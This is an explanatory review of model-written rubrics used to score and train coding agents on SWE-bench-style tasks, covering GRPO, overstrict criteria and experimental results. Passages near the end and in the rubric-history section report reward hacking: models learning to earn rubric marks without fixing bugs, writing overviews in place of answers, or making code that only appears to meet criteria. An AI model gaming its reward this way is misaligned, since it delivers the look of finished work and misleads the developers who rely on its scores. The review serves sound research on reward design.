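# Model-written rubrics as rewards for training coding agents, and the risk that they demand more than the task requires

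## How coding agents are graded in training, and what makes a grader too strict

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits the files of a software project (its repository) and runs commands over many steps to complete a task, such as fixing a bug. Developers train these agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, some procedure scores the result, and a learning algorithm makes the behavior that led to high scores more likely. The score usually comes from running tests on the agent's code. A newer method uses a rubric, a list of weighted criteria in plain language. One language model, the rubric generator, writes the rubric for each task, and a second model, the judge, decides which criteria the agent's code meets.

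Rubrics can cover things that tests leave out. But they can also be overstrict, marking down code that does everything the task asked because it differs from the one solution the rubric describes. Researchers disagree about how much harm this does and whether rubrics should replace tests, supplement them or stay out of training.

### From a bug report to a reward

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from open-source projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains its design with worked examples, one of which comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reports that the function `kernS`, which turns text into an algebraic expression, crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The error is that the program reads a variable called `kern` before giving it a value.

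The agent receives the text of this report and a copy of the repository from before the repair. It might search for the function, reproduce the crash, edit a few lines, try the input again and stop. One complete attempt is called a rollout, and the code changes it produces are called a patch. A grading program then applies the patch and runs tests hidden from the agent. Tests labelled FAIL_TO_PASS fail on the old code and must pass on the new code. For `kernS`, the new test is a single line that checks whether the function returns the right expression for the string in the report. Tests labelled PASS_TO_PASS passed before the change and must still pass, so that a patch cannot repair one function by breaking another. If every test in both groups passes, the task counts as solved, and in training the agent receives a reward of 1. Otherwise the reward is 0.

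The tasks descend from an older and larger set, *SWE-bench*. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python projects. They selected merged pull requests that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests with and without the rest of the change, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. The reference patch for each task is the human-written fix that the project merged, which on average changes about 33 lines in 1.7 files. A median of 51 further tests per task check that existing behaviour still works.

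An agent does not have to reproduce the reference patch, and Jimenez and colleagues consider this freedom one of the benchmark's strengths. But the tests were usually written to check one particular fix. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user noticed that a text-processing class accepts an argument called `copy` but ignores it, and asked whether they had missed something. The maintainers decided to retire the argument, so the hidden test checks for a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers settled on in a discussion the agent cannot read. An agent that made `copy` work as advertised would fail. Cases like this one led to SWE-bench Verified, for which OpenAI had 93 software developers screen the original tasks. They flagged 61.1% of a large sample for tests that might reject valid solutions.

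SWE-bench Verified is meant for testing coding agents, though researchers sometimes train on part of it and test on the rest. Training sets for coding agents are mostly built the same way. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, lists successors that extend the method to Java and other languages, issues with images, and, in SWE-bench Pro, longer and harder tasks.

### What the score is for

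A verifier is any procedure that scores a patch, such as a test suite, a classifier that estimates whether the patch is correct, or a rubric applied by a judge. The score has three main uses, and scoring errors have different consequences in each.

In best-of-K selection, which happens after training, the agent makes K attempts at the same task and submits the one with the highest score. The choice can greatly affect how many tasks are solved. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, sampled 16 rollouts per task from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Picking one at random solved 22.6% of SWE-bench Verified, while using the hidden tests to pick would have solved 51.4%. Newly reported bugs have no hidden tests, so a practical verifier has to recover as much of that gap as it can without them.

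Verifiers also filter training data. A developer collects many rollouts, discards those with low scores and trains the agent to imitate the rest. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) describes Repairity, a program-repair system that uses tests mainly as this kind of filter and ranks the candidates by a learned preference score.

The most demanding use is as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the agent's later behaviour depends on each score. A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced to train a mathematics model. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same task and compares them with one another. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the resulting number, the advantage, is entirely a matter of how an answer compares with its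 peers. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose an agent attempts the SymPy task eight times and two patches pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The algorithm then raises the probability of every token (roughly, every word fragment) that the agent produced in the passing rollouts and lowers it for the failing ones. A limit on the size of each step and a penalty for drifting from the starting model keep the updates small. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

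### Where tests fall short

Running a project's tests requires rebuilding the environment they once ran in, with the right versions of the language and every library. This is tedious and often fails. *SWE-Factory* (2025) describes an automatic pipeline for this. Using the small model GPT-4.1-mini, the pipeline produced valid task environments for 269 of 671 issues (40.1%), at about 4.5 cents each. The obstacle was the low yield rather than the price, though stronger models may well do better. Masud and colleagues class issue resolution as a task with an "expensive oracle", meaning that a trustworthy check exists but is expensive to run. They still recommend tests as the main reward wherever a repository has them.

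The training signal is also all-or-nothing. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents that both receive zero. One reproduces the bug and finds the responsible module but does not finish, while the other looks through unrelated files. On hard tasks, where whole groups of attempts fail, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

Tests can also accept bad patches. The new check for `kernS` covers only one input, so it would pass a patch that recognised that string and returned the expected answer. OpenAI's reviewers gave the check their best grade because they judged, correctly, that it would accept any valid solution. Their grades measured only whether tests reject good patches. The reviewers could report tests that accept bad ones only in a box for free comments.

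### How rubrics became rewards

Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to mark essays consistently. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces their spread through language-model research, where researchers first used them to evaluate answers and then, from about 2025, to train models on a large scale. Good rubrics were expensive to write. For HealthBench, a medical benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria. Training needs new criteria for tens of thousands of prompts, so researchers had language models write them.

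In July 2025, *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues) used model-written rubrics as training rewards for medicine and science. OpenAI models wrote 7 to 20 criteria per question using a reference answer, a smaller model judged 16 sampled answers to each question, and GRPO updated the model being trained. The best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's plain rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues also point out that a test-based reward is a special case of a rubric reward, with "the tests pass" as the only criterion.

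*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) appeared the same month and applied a similar idea to 130,000 everyday instructions. A model first produced answers of varying quality, then wrote a checklist of the ways an answer could fail. Weighted checklist scores determined which answer in each pair was better, and the model trained on those preferences. In early experiments, models learned to satisfy the checklist by writing an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers responded by adding the same criterion for every instruction, which required the answer to address the request directly.

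Rubric methods were extended to coding agents in 2026. Raghavendra and colleagues used rubrics to select patches. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a 17.5% gain in completed patches after training on SWE-bench with a rubric-based reward. A patch counts as completed if it is not empty and runs without error, even if it is incorrect. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) also applies rubrics to the agent's conduct, with criteria for which files it should visit, what kind of edit it should make and how many steps it may take. GRPO carried over with little change. It is the optimiser for eight of the nineteen rubric methods that Shan and Shao list in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026).

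### The weighted score

Most of these systems combine the judge's verdicts in the same way. Criterion i has a weight wᵢ, and the judge gives it a mark sᵢ of 1 if the patch meets it and 0 if not. The score is the share of the total weight that the patch earns:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Raghavendra and colleagues give rubric items a weight of 1 for nice-to-have, 2 for important and 3 for must-have. An invented rubric for the SymPy bug illustrates the scoring with three patches. Patch A is correct because it moves the line that uses `kern` to a place where the variable already has a value. Patch B gives `kern` a value at the top of the function, which fixes the reported crash but produces wrong algebra for some similar strings. Patch C catches the error and returns nothing.

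| Criterion | Weight | Patch A (correct) | Patch B (wrong) | Patch C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right expression for the reported string | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right expressions for similar strings | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `kern` receives a value at the top of the function | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the file that contains `kernS` changes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Existing tests stay as they are | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
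| Score S | 10 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The criterion about the top of the function makes the rubric too strict because it describes one way of fixing the bug, but the bug report doesn't specify how to fix it.

A judge can also read the whole rubric and give a single overall rating, instead of marking each criterion and adding up the marks. Gunjal and colleagues tried both methods and got their best results with the single rating. However, this method makes an overstrict criterion harder to trace, because no separate mark shows how much it lowered the rating.

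### Three meanings of "learned"

Papers use the terms "learned rubrics" and "generated rubrics" for quite different procedures. Often a general-purpose model writes the rubric on request. Gunjal and colleagues produced their rubrics this way, and so did Raghavendra and colleagues for most of theirs, using a generator (Claude Sonnet 4.5) that explores the repository before it writes. The model is not trained on rubrics, and in the basic recipe nobody checks the criteria against patches known to be correct.

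Other groups train a model to write rubrics. Liu, Xu and colleagues, in *OpenRubrics*, show a model a preferred and a rejected answer, ask for criteria that explain the preference, discard rubrics that fail to reproduce it, and fine-tune a smaller model on the rest. One of their examples asks for the sentence "I was delighted to hear from you" in the negative, and the criteria derived from the two answers include keeping the original grammatical structure. "Hearing from you did not delight me" would fail that criterion, though the request does not obviously rule it out. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) trains the rubric generator with GRPO, giving it a reward of 1 when its rubric scores the preferred answer above the rejected one and 0 otherwise. The paper notes that telling two answers apart is a different target from being faithful to the task. A criterion can separate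 the two answers well and still require something the task never mentioned.

A rubric can also be fitted to test results. Yao and colleagues have a strong model compare past rollouts that passed the tests with others that failed, and draft criteria from the differences. They keep a draft only if its scores agree better with the test results than the previous draft's did, then search for the criterion weights that give the best agreement. This is evidence that the rubric predicts success, but a criterion can predict success without being required by the task. For example, agents that reproduce a bug before editing may succeed more often. A criterion that rewards this habit would then predict success, but it would also lower the score of an agent that wrote a correct patch without reproducing the bug.

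### What "too strict" means

A task's specification consists of the written request and the obligations a competent developer would understand it to imply. Let P be the set of patches that meet the specification, T the set that pass the hidden tests, and R the set that score at or above some threshold on the rubric. A criterion is overstrict if at least one patch in P fails it. A verifier makes a false rejection when it rejects a patch in P, and a false acceptance when it accepts a patch outside P. Some papers call these false negatives and false positives.

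An overstrict criterion does not always cause a false rejection. Raghavendra and colleagues use a threshold of 0.7 when they compare rubrics with tests, so a patch can lose up to 30% of the weight and still pass. Patch A loses exactly 30% and passes. The 2025 checklist paper counts an answer as acceptable only if it meets every item, so a single overstrict item is enough to reject a good answer.

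Because T is easy to compute and P is not, researchers usually compare rubrics with tests. This comparison can make a correct rubric look too strict, or hide the fact that a rubric is too strict. If no hidden test covers the strings on which Patch B goes wrong, Patch B belongs to T but not to P, and a rubric that rejects it is stricter than the tests but correct. In the scikit-learn task, any patch that fails the criterion "using `copy` raises a deprecation warning" also fails the hidden test, so a rubric with this criterion looks no stricter than the tests. But it is stricter than the specification, because it rejects a patch that makes the argument work. Patches in T but outside R therefore reflect both the rubric's errors and the tests' oversights, but not the errors that the rubric shares with the tests.

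Determining P takes human judgement in each case, and some bug reports are too vague for two competent developers to agree on it. Reference patches offer a partial check, because maintainers accepted them and they pass the tests. When Raghavendra and colleagues graded the reference patches for SWE-bench Verified, the patches averaged 0.82 under rubrics written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They lost marks most consistently on criteria about which files to edit and how much to change. Some of the loss may come from the judge's misreading or real flaws in the human fixes, but criteria about where to edit are exactly where one would expect a rubric to require one solution when others would work. Under rubrics from the weaker Qwen3-32B, the same patches averaged 0.67, below the 0.7 threshold.

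A correct patch can pass a rubric's threshold and still not be selected. If Patch A is correct and scores 0.7, and Patch B is wrong and scores 0.8, best-of-K selection submits Patch B even though the rubric accepts both. With the threshold raised to 0.75, the rubric rejects Patch A, but selection would still rank Patch A first if its only rival were the lower-scoring Patch C. Yao and colleagues make the general point that selection only needs the right order within a group of attempts at the same task, however distorted the scores are.

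An overstrict criterion that every attempt fails therefore does not affect a ranking. It shrinks all the scores by the same factor, which GRPO cancels when it divides by the standard deviation. But it can push correct attempts below a filter's fixed threshold. If two must-have criteria that no attempt meets were added to the ten points of the SymPy rubric, the highest possible score would fall to 10/16, or about 0.63. A filter set at 0.7 would then discard every correct rollout for that task.

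## The case for rubrics written from the repository in place of running tests

An experienced developer reviewing a fix for an unfamiliar bug usually starts by reading the relevant code, tracing what calls it, and looking at how the project handles similar cases, to work out what a good fix must do. *Agentic Rubrics* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), an article from the data company Scale AI, argues that language models can verify patches in much the same way. One agent explores the repository and writes a rubric listing what a good fix must do, and a judge then checks each patch against it without running any code.

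Raghavendra and colleagues argue that a rubric avoids the weaknesses of the alternatives because it describes a correct fix in words and draws on the details of the repository. Where a project's own tests are missing or won't run, an agent can write new ones, but they have to run without errors and distinguish good patches from bad ones. An agent can instead write its own fix and compare the candidates with it, but then a correct patch that fixes the bug differently scores badly. The option that takes the least compute is to show a judge only the bug report and the patch, but the judge then can't see the rest of the repository.

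Some tasks also have too many good solutions for one set of tests to cover. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks written by senior engineers, uses rubrics for this reason, with a median of 22 criteria per task. Grading still relies partly on running code, since the evidence for 44 of the tasks includes automatic checks, mostly the repository's own tests.

### How the agent writes the rubric

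The rubric agent is an ordinary coding agent with different instructions. It works in SWE-agent, an open-source program that lets a language model search files, open them and run shell commands. It receives the bug report and the repository as it stood before the fix, and has 30 turns. It cannot access the hidden tests, the reference patch or the project's version history. Its instructions are to read the relevant code, think about how to solve the task, and write a file of criteria without attempting the fix.

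Raghavendra and colleagues group the criteria under four axes. The examples below come from the rubric for a bug in Django, a Python web framework. Django's database queries have an `ordered` property, which should be true only if the results arrive in a defined order. The bug was that the property was true for some queries that group their results, even though the database did no sorting.

| Axis | Criteria per rubric | What the axis covers | Example, in paraphrase |
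|---|---|---|---|
| File change | 4–8 | Edits are small, well placed and sufficient | Changes the `ordered` property in `django/db/models/query.py` so that it checks for grouping |
| Spec alignment | 3–6 | The patch does what the report asks | `ordered` stays true when the programmer has explicitly asked for an order |
| Integrity | 3–6 | No cheating and no collateral damage | Does not skip existing tests or remove their assertions |
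| Runtime | 3–6 | The code would behave properly when run | Works out `ordered` without contacting the database |

The agent weights each criterion from 1 to 3, and the judge marks it 0 or 1. The judge sees the bug report, the patch and the rubric, but not the repository. It also doesn't see the coding agent's reasoning, because earlier research found that an agent's own account of its work can sway a verifier.

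Because the judge cannot look anything up, the instructions forbid generic criteria. Each criterion must state one requirement and tie it to exact files, functions or strings. This makes grading easy, but it can easily make the criteria too strict. A patch that corrected `ordered` by changing the query data the property reads would fail the first example in the table, even if the patch worked.

### Choosing among sixteen patches

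Raghavendra and colleagues tested the method on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Two open models, Qwen3-32B and the code-specialized Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, each made 16 attempts at every task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rubrics, and GPT-5, at its low reasoning setting, scored the patches against them. A task counted as solved if the highest-scoring patch passed the hidden tests.

The rival methods use the same two models, except for self-consistency, in which a program picks the patch whose text most resembles the other 15. For the patch classifier, GPT-5 reads the report and the patch and estimates whether the patch is correct. For generated tests, Claude explores the repository and writes a test script with at least ten cases. For patch similarity, Claude writes its own fix and GPT-5 rates how close each candidate is to it on a scale from 1 to 5.

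| Method of choosing | Qwen3-32B, tasks solved (%) | Qwen3-Coder, tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Self-consistency | 33.2 | 47.6 |
| Generated tests | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Patch similarity | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| Patch classifier | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Agentic Rubrics | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Hidden tests (upper bound) | 51.4 | 65.6 |

Rubrics closed about 62% of the gap between random choice and the upper bound for Qwen3-32B, and 56% for Qwen3-Coder. The patch classifier, the next-best method, closed 50% and 41%. Rubrics' lead over the classifier is modest, at 18 to 20 tasks out of 500, but it appears with both agents. Their lead over generated tests is larger and more surprising, because those tests run the code. The benefit of rubrics also depends on the agent. When Yao and colleagues later had stronger agents make eight attempts per task, rubrics of this kind beat random choice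 by only 4.2 and 1.1 points.

These results may understate the rubrics' quality. A task counts as solved if the patch passes the hidden tests, so a rubric gets no credit for not selecting a patch that the tests wrongly accept. Raghavendra and colleagues judged that somewhat more than half of the failed criteria in such disagreements between rubric and tests pointed to substantive problems.

They also compared the scores directly with the test results for the Qwen3-32B patches and found a ROC-AUC of 0.886. This means that a randomly chosen passing patch scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one about 89% of the time, counting ties as half. Random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect verifier 1. The figure appears to cover patches from all tasks together, so many of the pairs compare a patch for an easy task with one for a hard task. Best-of-K selection and GRPO depend on comparisons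 within a single task, where the scores may be less accurate.

Passing patches mostly scored between 0.85 and 1, losing marks mainly on the file change criteria. Failing patches often scored around 0.4 to 0.5, with a wide spread. They lost marks for misplaced edits, missed requirements and runtime problems but did well on integrity, so most were honest attempts that failed.

Rubrics could help in training because they would usually give different scores to patches that all fail the tests. For 48.6% of the tasks, none of Qwen3-32B's 16 patches passed the hidden tests. GRPO learns nothing from these groups when test results are the reward, but with rubric scores the agent could learn from its better failures. This assumes that a failing patch with a higher score is closer to a correct one. The selection results can't establish that, since they depend only on which patch scores highest.

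### What it costs

Writing a rubric cost an average of 24.5 cents per task, compared with 49.9 cents for a set of generated tests and 64 cents for a generated patch. Judging each attempt against the rubric added 0.3 cents. For 16 attempts, the total was about 29 cents with rubrics, 52 cents with generated tests and 74 cents with patch similarity. The patch figure comes from a version with 50 turns instead of 30, which raised its result for Qwen3-32B to 36.6%, still four points below rubrics. A developer pays for each rubric only once, so the cost per attempt falls further in training, where an agent may attempt the same task many times.

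All three methods use an expensive model to write something new. Where a project already has good tests, an automatic pipeline such as SWE-Factory can sometimes rebuild the environment for less money. Rubrics therefore save money mainly in repositories where such pipelines fail.

The experiment included no repositories of that kind. Every SWE-bench Verified task comes with a working environment, and the rubric agent used a shell to explore the code inside it. Only the scoring was done without running code. The rubric agent mostly searches and reads, so it might manage well without a working environment. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of not having one on bug-fixing agents, which have more use for it. Strong models solved 3.0 to 13.9 percentage points fewer tasks when they could not run the project.

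### What exploring the repository adds

To isolate the value of exploring the repository, Raghavendra and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write rubrics from the bug report alone. Results fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder. Qwen3-32B dropped to 36.6%, slightly below the patch classifier, so with this agent the checklist format had no advantage over the classifier unless the rubric writer had read the code. Qwen3-Coder still reached 52.8%, more than two points above the classifier.

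In two tasks, Claude's criteria named specific classes only after it had read the repository. One task concerned how a parser handles comparisons such as "less than". Without the repository, Claude asked that the patch target the code paths for relational operators and leave other operators alone. After searching the parsing folder and reading about a hundred lines, it asked for a `visit_Compare` method in the class `EvaluateFalseTransformer`. The other task concerned displaying keyboard keys in documentation. Claude asked for a change to whichever file generates the HTML when it lacked the repository, and named the class `KeyboardTransform` in `transforms.py` when it had access.

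A judge who sees only the patch can't easily tell which code paths handle relational operators, but can check whether a named method is there. Raghavendra and colleagues argue that vague criteria lead to false acceptances for this reason. But the specific criterion would also reject a patch that handled comparisons correctly somewhere else in the parser, which the vague one would accept. Exploring the repository makes criteria both clearer and narrower, and the gains of 4.0 and 1.4 points are net of any harm from the narrowing.

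### Who can write the rubric

The quality of the model writing the rubrics mattered more than access to the repository. On Qwen3-Coder's patches, about 54% of tasks were solved with rubrics from Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro, compared with about 45% with rubrics from Qwen3-Coder itself or Meta's Code World Model, and about 43% with rubrics from Qwen3-32B. Rubrics from the weaker models were worse than none, since 50.2% of tasks were solved when GPT-5 read the patches without a rubric.

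Part of the shortfall could come from tasks with no readable rubric, where every patch scores zero. Qwen3-32B produced a readable rubric file for only 74.6% of tasks, compared with 97.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But if those failures were spread evenly over easy and hard tasks, Qwen3-32B's readable rubrics would still have led to only about 44%. Raghavendra and colleagues instead attribute the shortfall to less detailed rubrics, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote more than 20 criteria per task, about twice as many as Qwen3-32B. Detail cannot fully explain it either, because Gemini 3 Pro did as well as Claude with far fewer criteria.

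Models that write weak rubrics can improve with training. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 2,000 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 exploring a repository and writing a rubric. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model to classify patches, using 4,696 patches with known test results. The trained rubric writer was substantially better at selecting patches than the trained classifier, and better than the untrained model in either role. It also made fewer formatting errors, and its rubrics became similar in length to Claude's.

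This is among the most useful results for anyone who wants to do without tests, because the 2,000 records contain no test results, and a developer could collect more from repositories whose code can't be run. But the comparison favours the rubric writer, because GPT-5, a much stronger model, grades patches against the rubrics throughout the paper, while the trained classifier gets no help from another model.

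Another experiment in the paper is evidence against dropping tests altogether. Raghavendra and colleagues combined rubric scores with the results of generated tests, and the combination selected better patches than either method alone. Running code evidently supplied information that the rubric and judge lacked, even when the tests were the weaker verifier.

### From choosing patches to training on the scores

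Raghavendra and colleagues did not train a coding agent on rubric scores, but they present reinforcement learning as the next step and list the problems they expect. An agent could learn to earn marks without fixing the bug (reward hacking). Its patches will change as it improves, so criteria that suited early patches may not suit later ones. A single score for a long attempt does not show which steps earned it. They also acknowledge that some criteria over-specify the fix, and suggest that people review and edit the rubrics.

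A classifier's success at selecting the best of several patches is weak evidence that it will work as a reward, because reinforcement learning uses the score of every attempt, not just the highest. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) built two patch classifiers in *SWE-RM* that improved selection almost equally, by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When they were used as rewards, one produced steady improvement, while the other made training unstable until it collapsed. The failed classifier's ROC-AUC was 0.095 lower, and its scores were a much poorer guide to the probability that a patch was correct.

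By this standard, the rubrics' ROC-AUC of 0.886 is encouraging. But their scores are not probabilities of passing. A patch that earns half the marks is far more likely to fail than to pass, so a reward of 0.5 may be too high. GRPO removes only the part of this error that all attempts at a task share.

A Scale AI team that included three of the four Agentic Rubrics researchers found direct evidence of reward hacking when it trained models on rubric scores in medicine and science. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used three stronger models to check criteria that the training judge had newly begun to mark as met. With a weak judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training in medicine. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Even after training with the strong judge, judges with the rubric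 preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but less accurate and less concise.

Coding rubrics on the four axes may offer some protection because many of their criteria penalise unnecessary edits, whereas the medical and scientific rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of content. But the judge works only from the text of a patch, so an agent under training could learn to write code that merely looks as if it meets a criterion.

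Later training work has borrowed parts of the method while keeping other safeguards. *SWE-TRACE* uses a similar kind of rubric, with criteria for files and edits. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses one set of human-designed rubrics for all tasks, and these concern the agent's conduct. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) derives a rubric from a manual study of failed attempts and adds the rubric's scores to rule-based rewards. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026), by Dong, Zhao and colleagues at the Chinese company Xiaomi, uses in large-scale training a grader that inspects the repository, but only to rank attempts that have already passed the tests.

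Zeng and colleagues provide the best evidence that verdicts from reading code can replace tests in training. Their verifier writes two to four questions about the task, such as where the fix should take effect and what else might break. Sub-agents search the repository for answers using read-only tools, and the verifier gives the probability that the patch is correct. Zeng and colleagues trained one copy of a 9-billion-parameter agent with GRPO on these probabilities and a second copy on real test results.

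| Training stage and reward | SWE-bench Verified (%) | SWE-bench Multilingual (%) | SWE-bench Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| After training on the verifier's scores | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
| After training on test results | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |

The two rewards gave similar results, partly because neither changed the agent much. On the multilingual benchmark, where reinforcement learning helped most, the verifier raised the score by 2.3 points and tests raised it by 3.6. The method also depends on more than the repository. The verifier reads the reference patch, which exists for old bugs but not new ones, and Zeng and colleagues trained it on 3,700 issues with known test results. The results therefore show that an agent can learn from verdicts reached without running its code, but they leave open whether a rubric would be good enough if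 the agent writing it had seen neither a solution nor a test result. *SWE-Critix* (Hu and Chong, 2026) still listed a similar question about its own trained verifier as future work in October 2026.

In the one reported attempt to train a coding agent on rubrics written without test results, Yao and colleagues had a relatively weak model write the rubrics. In these preliminary experiments, the rubric scores gave only weak guidance, and the agent did not match one trained on tests. The researchers thought a stronger rubric writer might succeed, but they used rubrics fitted to test results in their main training experiment.

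## The case for rubrics fitted to recorded outcomes

Poor attempts can score well on a criterion that sounds sensible. For their main experiments, Yao and colleagues started from attempts whose test results they already knew, and trusted each criterion only to the extent that attempts with better results scored higher on it. Their method, Contextual Early Reward (CER), also grades attempts before they end. In training, the agent stops after 40 steps, and a rubric score for those steps replaces the test result.

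The method builds its rubrics from test results, so it doesn't help with projects whose tests won't run. For tasks with working tests, it offers a more informative reward that takes less compute.

### Writing criteria from passes and failures

The agent first makes several full attempts at each training task, and the hidden tests score them. A strong teacher model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then receives the task, the first 40 steps of every attempt and the final scores, and writes one to six criteria that would help rank the attempts correctly. The criteria may refer only to what is visible by step 40. Each has a scale from 1 to 5 that describes the evidence needed for each mark.

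A cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judges the same attempts against the criteria. Yao and colleagues compare its scores with the test results using pairwise agreement. If D is the set of pairs (i, j) in which attempt i did better on the tests than attempt j, and S is the rubric score, then

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{number of pairs in } D \text{ with } S_i > S_j}{\text{number of pairs in } D}$$

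Guessing would give about 50% agreement. When a criterion orders pairs wrongly, the teacher receives those pairs and rewrites the criterion. The new version replaces the old one only if agreement rises. The teacher cannot delete a criterion at this stage, but the next stage can set its weight to zero.

That stage searches for better weights than the ones the teacher proposed. Starting from 12 sets of weights, a program changes one weight at a time to whichever value between 0 and 5 gives the best agreement. It then tries replacing a criterion with an unused one. At most six criteria keep a weight above zero. To avoid relying on a few unreliable marks, the program tests the weights on 200 altered copies of the judge's marks, in which each mark has a 10% chance of rising by one point and a 10% chance of falling by one.

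Yao and colleagues fitted the weights on 13,639 pairs, which raised agreement from 66.41% to 72.88% on 3,410 other pairs. But the two sets of pairs involve the same attempts. If the weights correctly place attempt 1 above attempt 2, and attempt 2 above attempt 3, they must also place attempt 1 above attempt 3, even if that pair was not used in the fitting. The gain is therefore weak evidence of how the weights would perform on new attempts, and weaker evidence of how they would perform on new tasks.

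### When fitting removes an overstrict criterion

The invented SymPy rubric from the first section had an overstrict criterion, which required `kern` to receive its value at the top of the function. The correct Patch A scored 0.7, while the wrong patches B and C scored 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose the tests are thorough, so that only Patch A passes. Two pairs then have different test results, A–B and A–C, and the rubric orders only A–C correctly, so its agreement with the tests is 50%. If the search sets the weight of the overstrict criterion to zero, Patch A rises to 1, Patch B falls to 0.71, and agreement rises to 100%.

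But the actual hidden test checks only the string in the bug report, so Patch B would pass too. Only the pairs A–C and B–C would then have different results. The original rubric already orders both correctly, so the search can't improve on it by changing anything. Fitting could even increase the overstrict criterion's weight if every recorded attempt that passed happened to set `kern` at the top of the function.

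Some of CER's criteria prescribe a particular fix. For a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, one criterion confines the repair to the function `_cstack` and specifies which matrix the code should copy into which block. Other criteria reflect the benchmark more than the code. Those about submitting the patch properly, for example in a format the grading program can read, carry 9.5% of the total weight. They predict test results well because an unreadable patch fails every test, but a patch can meet them all and still be wrong.

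*DRACO* (2026), another method for training agents on long tasks, checks criteria against actual attempts more loosely. It instructs a model to drop any criterion that every attempt would meet, and to keep criteria about conduct only if they "causally predict success or failure". A criterion that every attempt fails may stay, on the grounds that an ideal attempt would meet it, so an overstrict criterion could also survive.

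### Training on the first 40 steps

Yao and colleagues compared CER with *Tmax* (2026), a recipe from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington for training agents that work through a command line. *Tmax* rewards only the final outcome, which in this experiment meant the share of tests passed. The agent was Qwen 3.5 9B, which made eight attempts at each task. The training configurations differed only in the reward and the number of steps used for learning.

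The researchers split SWE-bench Verified in three ways, called folds. Each fold has 250 tasks for training, 50 for choosing the best version of the agent and 200 for the final test. They kept projects separate where they could, but Django tasks appear on both sides of the split in two of the folds.

| Reward in training | Fold 0, solved (%) | Average of folds 1 and 2 (%) | Mean of all three (%) |
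|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 44.6 | about 44.5 | 44.5 ± 0.8 |
| Tests, learning from full attempts | 49.7 | 49.7 | 49.7 ± 1.1 |
| Tests, learning from the first 40 steps | 49.6 | 49.9 | 49.8 ± 0.8 |
| CER, first 40 steps | 52.7 | about 51 | 51.6 ± 0.9 |

CER's lead over full attempts scored by tests is 3.0 points in fold 0 but averages only a little over one point in the other two folds. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals that account for chance in the final evaluation but not in training. Repeating the training could also change the results, so the average lead of 1.9 points is promising but uncertain.

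The third row shows that learning from fewer steps does not explain the gain. A better explanation is that CER can give different scores to attempts that tests score the same. With test rewards, all eight attempts got the same score in 34.3% of groups, so the agent learned nothing from those groups. CER drops a group if its rubric scores span less than 0.18 or if a model finds strong evidence that all eight attempts are equivalent, but this happened to only 9.9% of groups. In about 40% of the groups that CER did use, either all eight attempts would have solved the task or all eight would have failed. It is hard to check whether the rubric ranked those attempts sensibly, because their final verdicts are the same.

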